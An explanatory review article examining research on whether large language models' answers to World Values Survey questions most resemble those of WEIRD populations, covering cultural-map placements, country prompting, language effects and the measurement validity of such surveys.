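# The WEIRD critique of large language models: whose values they match

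## What WEIRD means and what "Which Humans?" found

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. Some questions people ask it have no single right answer, such as whether most people can be trusted or whether immigration is good for a country. The most common answer varies by country, so a model's answer will be more similar to those of some populations than others. Since 2023, psychologists and language-technology researchers have argued that models' answers most resemble those of people in societies that are Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, or WEIRD. Their argument grew out of an older one about psychology itself.

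Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, argued that psychologists had been generalising about "humans" from a small and unusual group. They cited a count of leading journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. To see whether such samples could represent people in general, Henrich and colleagues gathered experiments that had compared populations. In the 1960s, for example, researchers had tested people in 16 societies, most of them small-scale, on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The strength of the illusion varied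 a good deal between societies. On many such measures, WEIRD people were near one end of the human range.

Henrich and colleagues coined the term WEIRD to make researchers ask who their participants were. The term does not divide the world into two kinds of society, and non-WEIRD countries may have little in common with each other. Henrich and colleagues left personal values out of their review because people already expected those to differ between societies, but most of the later research on language models measures values.

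The usual source of human answers for that research is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has since covered almost 120 societies. In each country, interviewers give a nationally representative sample a standard questionnaire on religion, family, politics, trust, immigration and other topics. Respondents choose among fixed options. For example, they say whether "most people can be trusted" or one needs to be very careful, and they rate from 1 to 10 how important it is to live in a democracy. The seventh round ran from 2017 to 2022.

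*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) points to two stages of training at which a model could acquire a cultural slant. The first is the training text, much of which comes from the internet. People outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to be online, or to write where an AI company will collect their words, and English's share of the text is far larger than its share of the world's speakers. The second is human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training shifts it towards the answers they prefer. Raters have their own ideas of what is harmful or offensive, and these ideas vary widely between societies.

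### GPT as one more country

Atari and colleagues, with Henrich as senior author, treated OpenAI's GPT as if it were one more country in the World Values Survey. They compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They put each survey question to GPT 1,000 times, which gave them a sample about the size of a country's. GPT's answers to the same question could vary because a language model chooses its words partly at random. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables to compare.

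"Which Humans?" identifies the model it tested only as "GPT" in its main text, with no version number. It calls GPT-4 the latest version, so the model was GPT-4 or an older one, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times.

Atari and colleagues first examined which populations GPT most resembled. They put all the variables on a common scale, measured the distance between every pair of populations, and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins the closest pair, then the next closest, until all the populations form a single tree. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group made up of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were farthest away. They found similar patterns when they repeated the comparison on six separate sets of questions, with GPT especially close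 to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

### How the correlation of −.70 works

The main result is a single number, r = −.70, and it takes two rounds of correlation to reach it. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Suppose an invented survey has four questions, each with answers from 0 to 10, and covers four invented countries:

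| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Similarity to GPT | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | | |
| Country A | 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 | .92 | 0.02 |
| Country B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 | .68 | 0.12 |
| Country C | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | .32 | 0.10 |
| Country D | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | .20 | 0.16 |

The first round correlates each country's row of average answers with GPT's row. Country A's answers rise and fall with GPT's, giving a correlation of .92, while Country D's track GPT's only weakly. In the second round, each country becomes a single point, with its similarity to GPT on one axis and its cultural distance from the United States on the other. The correlation across these four points is −.82, which means GPT tends to match a country less well the farther it is culturally from the United States. Atari and colleagues did the same with the real survey, for the 49 nations that had a published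 distance, and got −.70. Squaring this gives .49, so cultural distance from the United States accounts for about half of the variation in how well GPT matched a nation. The result was similar (−.72) when they used a rank correlation, and the relation remained when they accounted for the resemblance between neighbouring countries.

The distances come from Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, who borrowed a measure from population genetics. It rests on how often two people picked at random give different answers to a question. Call that rate H_T when the two come from both countries pooled together, and H_g when they come from the same country. The distance is then

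(H_T − H_g) / H_T

If 80% of people in one country and 40% in an equally large one answer yes to a question, two people drawn at random from the combined population disagree 48% of the time. Two people from the same country disagree 40% of the time on average. The distance is the difference between these rates divided by the first, 0.08 / 0.48, or about 0.17. It is 0 if both countries answer in the same proportions and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. The overall cultural distance is the average over all the questions.

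Muthukrishna and colleagues used the World Values Survey's rounds of 2005 to 2014, so both axes of the final graph rest on answers to the same survey. The correlation of −.70 is therefore less independent than it looks. If GPT's answers resemble American ones, countries whose answers differ from American ones will mostly differ from GPT's too. The correlation does show how steadily the match declines with cultural distance from the United States. The method also doesn't measure differences in the level of the answers. If a model scored two points above a country on every question, the first round of correlations would still give a perfect 1.

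### Shampoo, hair and beard

Survey answers are stated opinions, and how well they show a model's values is disputed. Atari and colleagues added two tasks of a different kind. In one, the triad task, a person sees three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and picks the two that belong together. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair by category (hair and beard), which psychologists call analytic thinking. People elsewhere more often pair by relationship (hair and shampoo), which psychologists call holistic thinking. The researchers gave GPT a set of 20 triads 1,100 times and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations. GPT's choices were closest to those of the Dutch, Finns, Swedes and Irish.

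The human data in this comparison are weaker than the survey's. All but one of the 31 populations took the task on an online research platform, and volunteers there are probably better educated and better connected than most people in their countries. The exception was the Mapuche, an indigenous people of South America, whom researchers interviewed individually.

The second task uses an old test of self-image in which people complete sentences beginning "I am". WEIRD people tend to name personal traits (athletic, hard-working), while others more often name family ties and social roles. Atari and colleagues told GPT to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentences, again 1,100 times, and the lists leaned heavily towards personal traits. The lists misrepresent people in general, since most people are not WEIRD. Henrich and colleagues had found a similar mistake in psychology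 journals thirteen years before.

### Nearest is not the same as near

The countries closest to GPT are not necessarily similar to it. To check their clustering, Atari and colleagues ran a principal components analysis, which condenses many variables into a few composite scales and ranks them by how much of the variation each captures. On the first two scales, which together captured 34.3% of the variation, GPT again fell near the WEIRD countries. On the third and fourth, it was an outlier from the human populations. Atari and colleagues say that GPT is unlike any human group, but least unlike WEIRD ones. The popular version of the finding, that ChatGPT thinks like a Westerner, leaves out its difference from all human groups.

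A second problem concerns the W in WEIRD, which stands for Western. Atari and colleagues also correlated GPT's similarity to each nation with three measures of development. The correlation was .85 for the United Nations' Human Development Index (a composite of income, schooling and life expectancy), .85 for income per head, and .69 for the share of people online. They took these figures as support, since WEIRD countries are rich and connected. But .85 is a stronger relation than the −.70 they found for cultural distance from the United States, though the two may not cover exactly the same nations. Perhaps GPT matched prosperous countries, and matched Western ones because so many of them are prosperous.

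Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), tested this by giving every country a separate score for each letter of WEIRD, to see which letters mattered. Western was a yes or no, following the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations. They measured Educated by years of schooling, Industrialised by an index of industrial performance, Rich by national income per head, and Democratic by a rating of political rights. Henrich has objected to splitting up the acronym like this, arguing that it was a rhetorical device with no theory behind its letters.

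The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Instruct on 47 questions about social values and compared its answers with those from 64 countries and territories. They skipped newer models such as GPT-4 because those tended to put nearly all their probability on one option and refused more often. The prompt told the model to act as an average person living in either an unnamed country or a named one. The researchers treated the probabilities the model assigned to each option as a distribution of answers, then calculated how much of it they would have to move, and how far, to match a country's distribution. For example, if 30% of the answers must move two steps on a four-point scale, the distance is 0.6. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 3, gives a score of 0.2. A lower score means a closer match.

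When the prompt named no country, a higher score on any one of the five WEIRD traits was associated with a closer match to the model. But rich countries also tend to be educated and democratic, so Qi and colleagues entered all five scores into one regression, which estimates the contribution of each while holding the others fixed. Rich contributed the most and Western the second most, while the contributions of the other three were too weak to distinguish from chance. Their clustering of countries gave a consistent result, with Russia and the main East Asian societies matching the model about as well as a group that held nearly all the Western countries. This matters for research design because psychologists who want a non-WEIRD comparison have often chosen East Asia.

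Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, found a different order of the WEIRD traits. They gave five models a broader set of World Values Survey questions and ranked countries by their similarity to each model. They then compared that ranking with the countries' ranking on each trait. The Democratic ranking matched most closely for all five models, while the Rich score did not clearly separate the countries a model matched from those it did not.

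| Letter | Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Instruct: regression coefficient (negative = closer match) | p-value | Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3.5: rank correlation (positive = closer match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | −0.32 | .047 | .28 |
| Educated | −0.12 | .355 | .24 |
| Industrialized | 0.01 | .908 | .15 |
| Rich | −0.47 | .004 | .17 |
| Democratic | −0.13 | .185 | .42 |

The columns measure slightly different things. Zhou and colleagues tested each letter separately, so their figure for Democratic includes whatever democracy shares with wealth and schooling. Their questions also covered politics and trust in institutions, where one would expect democracies to stand out. The regression separates the letters better, but it covers only 64 countries, and its result for Western only just passes the usual .05 threshold. In both studies, "Western" alone is a poor summary, but the order of the other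 letters is unsettled.

People within a country also differ by income and education. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models matched richer and better-educated respondents more closely, and matched the more Western countries of Europe better than the rest. A person's country explained about as much of the variation as 15 personal characteristics put together, and the two combined explained considerably more than either alone. The sample covers only Europe and Israel, so the results don't show how well the models match people in countries such as Ethiopia or Pakistan. But the study found the same tilt as Atari and colleagues, using a different questionnaire and models several generations newer than the one they tested.

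### "WEIRD in, WEIRD out"

Atari and colleagues thought models match WEIRD populations most likely because WEIRD people wrote most of their training text. They warned that larger models would not necessarily be less WEIRD if the training text stayed the same. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. A test would need models that differ in little besides their training text, and they had only one model, whose training text OpenAI had not published.

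Zhou and colleagues offer weak evidence for this. BLOOM, the least WEIRD of their five models, was trained on text in 46 languages, but it also differs from GPT in many other ways.

No one outside the companies knows how much of the training text comes from each country, so Qi and colleagues used three stand-ins: a country's number of internet users, the percentage of its people who are online, and a rating of its internet freedom, which covers obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. They then ran a mediation analysis, which splits the link between, say, wealth and a close match into an indirect part that runs through the stand-in and a direct part that does not.

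Internet freedom was the only factor that could account for a significant share of the slant, and most of the slant remained unexplained. The indirect part, through internet freedom, ranged from −0.15 to −0.22 and the direct part from −0.28 to −0.53, depending on the prompt and on whether the analysis started from Rich or Western. The number of internet users, which seems the most natural guide to how much text a country contributes, had no relation to the match, and Qi and colleagues dropped it from the analysis. This counts against the simplest form of the theory, in which the countries that write the most get the closest match.

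Internet freedom is also an ambiguous stand-in. Free countries tend to be rich and democratic, so the measure may reflect something else about them. Qi and colleagues suggest that it could partly reflect the second stage of training, since the people companies hire to rate answers may come from countries with a freer internet. Their data cannot separate the two stages, but companies could do so by publishing where their text and raters come from.

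### Newer models, and Spanish

In a March 2026 interview, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), Atari said his team had repeated the analysis on newer models and had also translated the survey questions into Spanish. The results stayed largely the same. To Atari, this suggests that the cause is the training text and human feedback rather than the language of the question. MacAndrew does not name the models or give figures, so the size of any change is unknown. Spanish is also an easy test, because it is spoken in Spain and in Uruguay, which was one of the two countries closest to GPT in the original study. Amharic or Urdu would have been a harder test.

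Atari also described new work in which his laboratory has models estimate the moral values of different countries. In the early results, the models are mostly right about the United States, Belgium and Germany, though they sometimes overrate how much Western societies care about equality. They are quite wrong, in systematic ways, about Egypt and Turkey. These errors of knowledge are separate from the slant in a model's own answers, but they make it harder to correct that slant by telling a model to answer as an Egyptian would.

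## Where models fall on the map of world values

Atari and colleagues compared GPT with each country on 262 survey variables. Political scientists often use the much smaller Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which turns answers to ten questions into a position on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of minorities and a wish for more say in public life. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

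### From ten questions to two coordinates

The answers come from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Five questions relate mainly to each axis. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same division.

| Axis | Question | Answer at the self-expression or secular end |
|---|---|---|
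| Horizontal | Happiness | Very happy |
| Horizontal | Trust in people | Most people can be trusted |
| Horizontal | Signing petitions | Have signed one |
| Horizontal | Homosexuality | Always justifiable |
| Horizontal | Post-materialist index: the two most important of four national aims | More say for the people and free speech, over order and stable prices |
| Vertical | Importance of God | Not at all important |
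| Vertical | Abortion | Always justifiable |
| Vertical | National pride | Not at all proud |
| Vertical | Greater respect for authority | A bad thing |
| Vertical | Autonomy index: qualities children should learn | Independence and determination, over faith and obedience |

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, rebuilt the map from surveys of 2005 to 2022, with 393,536 responses. They first standardised each question, subtracting the average answer and dividing by the spread, so that a ten-point question would not outweigh a two-option one. A principal components analysis then gave each respondent two scores, PC1 and PC2, which are weighted sums of the ten answers. They rotated the two components so that each question counted mainly towards one of them. Finally, they rescaled the scores with the survey organisation's own formulas:

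x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. The two components capture 39% of the variation in individual answers, so two people at the same point on the map can still disagree about abortion or trust.

The analysis excludes Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because the surveys lacked valid answers to at least one question in each, which leaves 107 countries and territories. All five have Muslim majorities, and the models were farthest from the African and Muslim countries, so the omission probably makes the average match look slightly better than it is.

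### Where the GPT models landed

Tao and colleagues put the ten questions, in English, to five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They first told the models to answer each question as "an average human being", then tried nine other wordings, with phrases such as "a typical person", "an individual" or "a world citizen". They turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words to get each model's most likely answer, and averaged its positions on the map across all ten wordings. They tested GPT-3 with only the first wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others.

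They measured how far each model was from each country by Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points:

d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

On the map, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4 to Australia. All four models were farthest from Jordan.

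All five models leaned towards self-expression to a similar degree. They varied more on the secular axis, with no trend over time. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular. The difference between GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o was small, although Tao and colleagues call GPT-4-turbo more traditional. On the map, GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 from the Netherlands and GPT-4o was 0.45 from it, so the two models were at most 0.66 apart.

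The method tends to push models towards the edges of the map because a country's position is an average of thousands of people who disagree, while a model's is an average of ten answers that may be identical. A model that answers every time that most people can be trusted gets the score of a country where everyone thinks so, which is true of no real country. Some of the questions also suit models poorly, such as how proud they are of their nationality and whether they have ever signed a petition.

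### An average human, or the model's own view?

Six of the ten wordings specified an "average" or "typical" human, person or individual. A model could take this as a request to estimate what most people would say, and a good estimate would fall near the middle of the map. Standardised scores average zero, so the formulas put the average survey respondent at about (0.38, −0.01). This is only roughly the average human, because countries' sample sizes are not proportional to their populations, but a position beside Finland is a poor estimate of humanity however the countries are weighted.

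GPT-4o's position on the map may reflect a preference for Nordic values, or the model may misestimate what people in general believe. Dolan (2026) describes a study in which models made that kind of error, overestimating the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimating those of non-Western ones.

The different wordings are a weak test of whether asking for an average produced the result. Three of them left out "average" and "typical" and told the model only that it was a human being, a person or an individual. Tao and colleagues saw no systematic effect of wording, which suggests that asking for an average did not produce the result on its own. But even these three told the model to play a human. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses a cleaner instruction, which tells models to use their default judgement and adopt no culture or persona. *Measurement Validity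 in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilt the map for 88 countries and also varied the tone of the prompt.

### How much of the distance is bias?

Even a model with no slant would be far from some countries, because it has one position and the countries are spread out. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, so the two countries are at least 3.90 apart, and no model could have an average distance from them of less than 1.95. GPT-4o's average was 2.15. A model halfway between them would be equally far from both, but at most 0.20 closer on average. The evidence of bias is which countries a model is near and which it is far from, and the average distance doesn't show this.

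A model can avoid the limit by giving different answers for different countries. Tao and colleagues tested this with what they call cultural prompting, or country prompting, in which they told each model that it was an average human being born and living in a named country. They did this for all 107 countries, again with ten wordings for every model except GPT-3.

| Model | Average distance by default | Average distance with country prompting | Countries that improved |
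|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries a model moved closer to is a poor guide to how much closer it moved. Country prompting moved GPT-3 closer to four countries in five, but its average distance fell by only 12%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. These reductions also don't measure how much bias the prompt removed, because country prompting would help even a model that started in the exact centre of the map, by giving it 107 positions instead of one. The average distance from that centre to the countries would be a useful comparison. The researchers compared the prompted answers with GPT's default instead, so it is unclear whether 107 tailored answers were better than one central answer.

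Country prompting worked almost perfectly for Jordan, where GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers were already so close to Finland's that most changes would make the match worse, but that doesn't explain the size of the error. When GPT-4o answered as a Finn, it was about as far from real Finns as its default answers were from the average country. Results were similar for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland. Taiwan's result is harder to explain, because the distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94 despite plenty of room to improve.

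Another difficulty with country prompting is the age of the survey data, some of which dates from 2005. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) placed models' answers for each country and survey round on the map. The models represented differences between countries better than changes within them.

### Twenty-five models in 2026

In June 2026 The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models and placed them on the same two axes as countries. Most landed in the secular, self-expression quarter, generally further from the centre than the countries there, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long excerpts from the article. Some of that difference could arise because a model's position comes from its own repeated answers, while a country's position averages the answers of people who disagree.

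The exception was Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. It scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly all countries. Yet when The Economist also gave the models questions from a survey of American voters, Grok was as liberal as the others on social issues. The map's vertical axis combines views on abortion, God, national pride and respect for authority, so Grok's position doesn't show which of these made it score as traditional. National pride is a plausible explanation, since a separate study covered by PsyPost found tendencies towards conservative nationalism in Grok's answers.

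The Chinese models were far apart. Even DeepSeek's two models, R1 and V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the secular axis, as Tunguz (2026) notes in *AI Worldviews*, a commentary on the chart. R1 was very close to GPT-4o. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash was next to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and these two leaned furthest towards self-expression. So a company's home country predicts little about a model's position. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compared ten Chinese and ten American models with survey respondents from both countries, likewise found that American values persist in Chinese models.

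Describing the models' values as American may be too specific. Tao and colleagues list the three nearest countries for four GPT models, and the United States is not on any of the lists. In 2026, The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported on a comparison of GPT, Claude Opus, Grok, Llama and Qwen with the World Values Survey. It suggested that the models' answers may fit Canadian values better than American ones.

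The Economist's test also included Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie's answers rated God as extremely important, expressed great pride in being British, and placed more weight on law and order than those of any leading model. This is only one model, but its training text differs from the others' in a known way, which is rare in this research. Its answers support Atari and colleagues' guess that a model's values come partly from its training text.

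### Role-play and forecasting

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested country prompting on four newer models, using 101 World Values Survey questions instead of the map's ten. They left out questions about happiness and life satisfaction because these make no sense for a model. The test covered 13 countries and seven languages, with each question in the language of the human respondents. They used four kinds of prompt: they gave the model only the translated question, had the user mention being from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

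The researchers measured the distance between each answer and the spread of human answers in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted this distance from the distance for the model's plain answer in English. A positive result means the prompt brought the model closer to the country's answers.

| Model | Distance of plain English answer | Gain: translation only | Gain: user's country | Gain: role-play | Gain: forecast |
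|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, which scored the same whether the prompt asked for a forecast or role-play. So GPT-5.4, for example, has some knowledge of other countries that it does not use when it plays a person from one of them. Gemini's forecasting score is less reliable than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave a usable answer only 79% of the time.

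These gains look much smaller than those of Tao and colleagues, but the two measures differ. Role-play removed about 9% of GPT-5.4's distance, against 35% for GPT-4o on the map. Here, each model gave one answer per question, which can't match a divided population. If 62% of a country says yes and the model says yes, the distance is still 0.38, the lowest possible for a single answer. The map's questions are also easier in one respect, because they include the importance of God, and naming a country helped most on religion. Trust in institutions and views of democracy were much harder. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions, and it missed how unusually high that trust is in China.

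Jordan had the largest forecasting gain for three of the four models. No model showed much gain for Britain, Canada or the United States, and Qwen's forecasts for those three countries were worse than its plain English answers. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, well-known contrasts between countries better than small differences between similar ones.

Improving a model's average match can also make its answers less varied. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models, training them further on survey answers from people in 14 countries. They then had the models play other respondents, with details such as sex, age and education. An alignment score measured how well the models' answers matched those of the real people, with partial credit for near misses. A diversity score measured how much answers differed between people from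 different countries, and was 37.9 for the real respondents.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2, fell below 11, and in one case to 0.5. Even before fine-tuning, the models' answers varied less between countries than people's did. The models had learned to give nearly everyone the same safe answer. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of the humans chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. That answer is wrong for most people, but seldom by more than one step. The experiment shows that a model's alignment score can rise while it becomes worse at telling countries apart, but not that country prompting has the same effect on large models.

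### Asking in the local language

Most people who use a model in Danish or Arabic will not say which country they are from, so their language may be the only indication. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether language alone is enough for a model's answers to reflect local opinion. They told six models, three from OpenAI and three from Google's Gemma family, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese and did not name a country. Another model then classified the imagined replies as for or against, and the researchers compared the shares in favour with those in real surveys.

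In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched people in the Netherlands. Three had an American slant in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Greater skill in a language did not reliably improve a model's match with its speakers. Gemma models with greater skill did match speakers better, but among OpenAI's models the relation was clearly positive only in English and was negative in Dutch. The best correlations were only about .4, and the models' answers were less consistent than those of human samples.

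The newer models do little better. In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, translating the question changed the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but the net gain was close to zero for three models and negative for Qwen. Models built for a particular language had no advantage over the best general ones. Jais, an Arabic model, predicted the answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans less accurately than all four general models did.

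The language of a question can still strongly affect the answer. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. When the shifted answers don't match the local population's, a possible reason is that models learn from what people publish in a language, which can differ from what they tell an interviewer. Hannah Waight and co-authors, in a paper discussed by The Economist (excerpted on Why Evolution Is True), put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English.

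## Do a model's survey answers show its values?

The studies so far infer a model's values from its answers to survey questions. This works fairly well with people, because someone who says religion is very important to them will usually say so again on a form that lists the options in reverse order. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether it works with models by examining three assumptions behind this research: that a model's match with a culture survives small changes to the test (stability), that a match on a few issues predicts a match on others (extrapolation), and that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people in a given country (steering). In tests of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, none of the three assumptions held in general.

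### Changing the form of the question

Khan and colleagues tested whether models' answers stayed stable when only the layout of the questions changed. They used 180 four-option questions with human answers from 15 countries. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and the model had to reply with either the option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences between countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of a step on a four-option question. All five models changed their answers significantly, and the average shift was often larger than that standard deviation.

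So a trivial choice of layout can shift a model's answers as much as a typical difference between countries. But the test measured how far the answers moved, not which country they ended up closest to. A model's answers could move by 0.114 and still be much closer to Britain's than to Pakistan's.

Earlier models had the cruder problem of favouring whichever answer was labelled "A". Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this when they gave 43 models questions from a US Census Bureau survey. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel out the bias, the answers were close to random. A model that answers at random will seem to match any population that is evenly divided. People have response biases too, though weaker ones, and Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like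 Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, found similar biases in nine models that answered World Values Survey questions.

A missing option can also make a model appear to have a preference. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people from one country or another, and reported that it valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the choice for 11 countries with "no preference" as an option, and GPT-4o picked it every time. When they removed the option, a ranking of countries reappeared. Some survey questions force a choice in the same way. The World Values Survey offers only two answers on whether most people can be trusted, and interviewers record "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it. A model told to reply with one of the listed options can't give that answer.

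How researchers get an answer from the model also matters. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four small open models 143 World Values Survey questions and measured the average squared difference between their answers and those of each country. Western countries differed from one another by 0.009 to 0.024, and the largest gap between any two countries, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. When a Mistral model gave its reasons first and chose its words partly at random, it was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as another Western country. With the randomness off, the same model was 0.188 away. Turning off randomness made all four models look farther from people. Tao and colleagues also turned it off, so their distances may be somewhat too large.

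### Extrapolation and steering

To test whether results on a few cultural dimensions extrapolate to others, Khan and colleagues used a 24-question survey that scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They divided 65 countries among the five models, had each model answer as a typical person from each of its 13 countries, and grouped the countries by their scores. Groups based on only one or two dimensions resembled those based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of real human scores, so this is a problem with short questionnaires and not with models in particular. It also applies to the ten questions behind the cultural map, so a model can match Sweden on those ten and differ from it on others.

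The steering test used the same 180 questions and 15 countries. Khan and colleagues told each model to imagine being a person from a given country and to convince readers that its answers came from a typical person there. The average distance between the models' answers and human ones was 6.14 times the average distance between one country and another. Khan and colleagues then used software to search for a better prompt, which included examples of real human answers, and the ratio fell to 1.94. For the best model it was 1.38. All three ratios are above 1, so people in another country were, on average, a better guide to a country's opinions than a model playing one of its citizens.

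The figure of 6.14 looks too large. If two countries typically differ by 0.114 on a question, 6.14 times that would put the models about 0.70 away from the people they are imitating, or two steps on a four-option question. Leading models are unlikely to have been that wrong on average across 180 questions. The figure of 1.94 is more plausible, though some of it arises because a single answer can't match a divided population, as in Wedgwood and colleagues' test.

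This result is compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that country prompting brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries. They compared the prompted model with the same model unprompted, while Khan and colleagues compared it with other countries. Suppose a model starts three units from Ghana on the map and a prompt moves it to two, while Nigeria is one unit from Ghana. Nigerians' answers are still a better guide to Ghana than the prompted model's. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that, across many countries, naming a country moved the answers toward that country's, but consistently not far enough.

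### Signal and noise on the cultural map

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much of a model's position on the cultural map is noise. Their paper, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, covers 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four small Chinese models and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic. For each model and each of the map's ten questions, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

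NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of answers spreads around its average.

- σ_seed is the spread of one model's answers when it gets the same question in the same words ten times.
- σ_prompt is the spread of its answers across 30 versions of the instructions. These combined Tao and colleagues' ten wordings with a neutral, friendly or combative tone.
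- σ_culture is the spread between the 12 models' average answers to the question.

Suppose a model's answers on abortion vary by 0.5 between runs and by 1.5 between prompts, while the average answers of different models vary by 1.6. The ratio is (0.5 + 1.5) / 1.6, or 1.25. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the usual difference between models.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that had enough answers, and the worst was 5.56. Answers about abortion were the least reliable. Larger models were not always steadier, since GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. Changing only the tone moved one Mistral model by 2.41 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in Tao and colleagues' test. That was the extreme case, and one of the Chinese models moved by at most 0.11.

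Despite its name, σ_culture contains no human data. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Swedish-looking answer, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio could be huge, even though the models as a group were far from Nigeria. The ratio therefore tests whether models can be told apart on the map, not whether models in general differ from non-Western populations. Testing for that difference would require putting the differences between countries in the denominator. Khan and colleagues' benchmark of 0.114 is closer to that.

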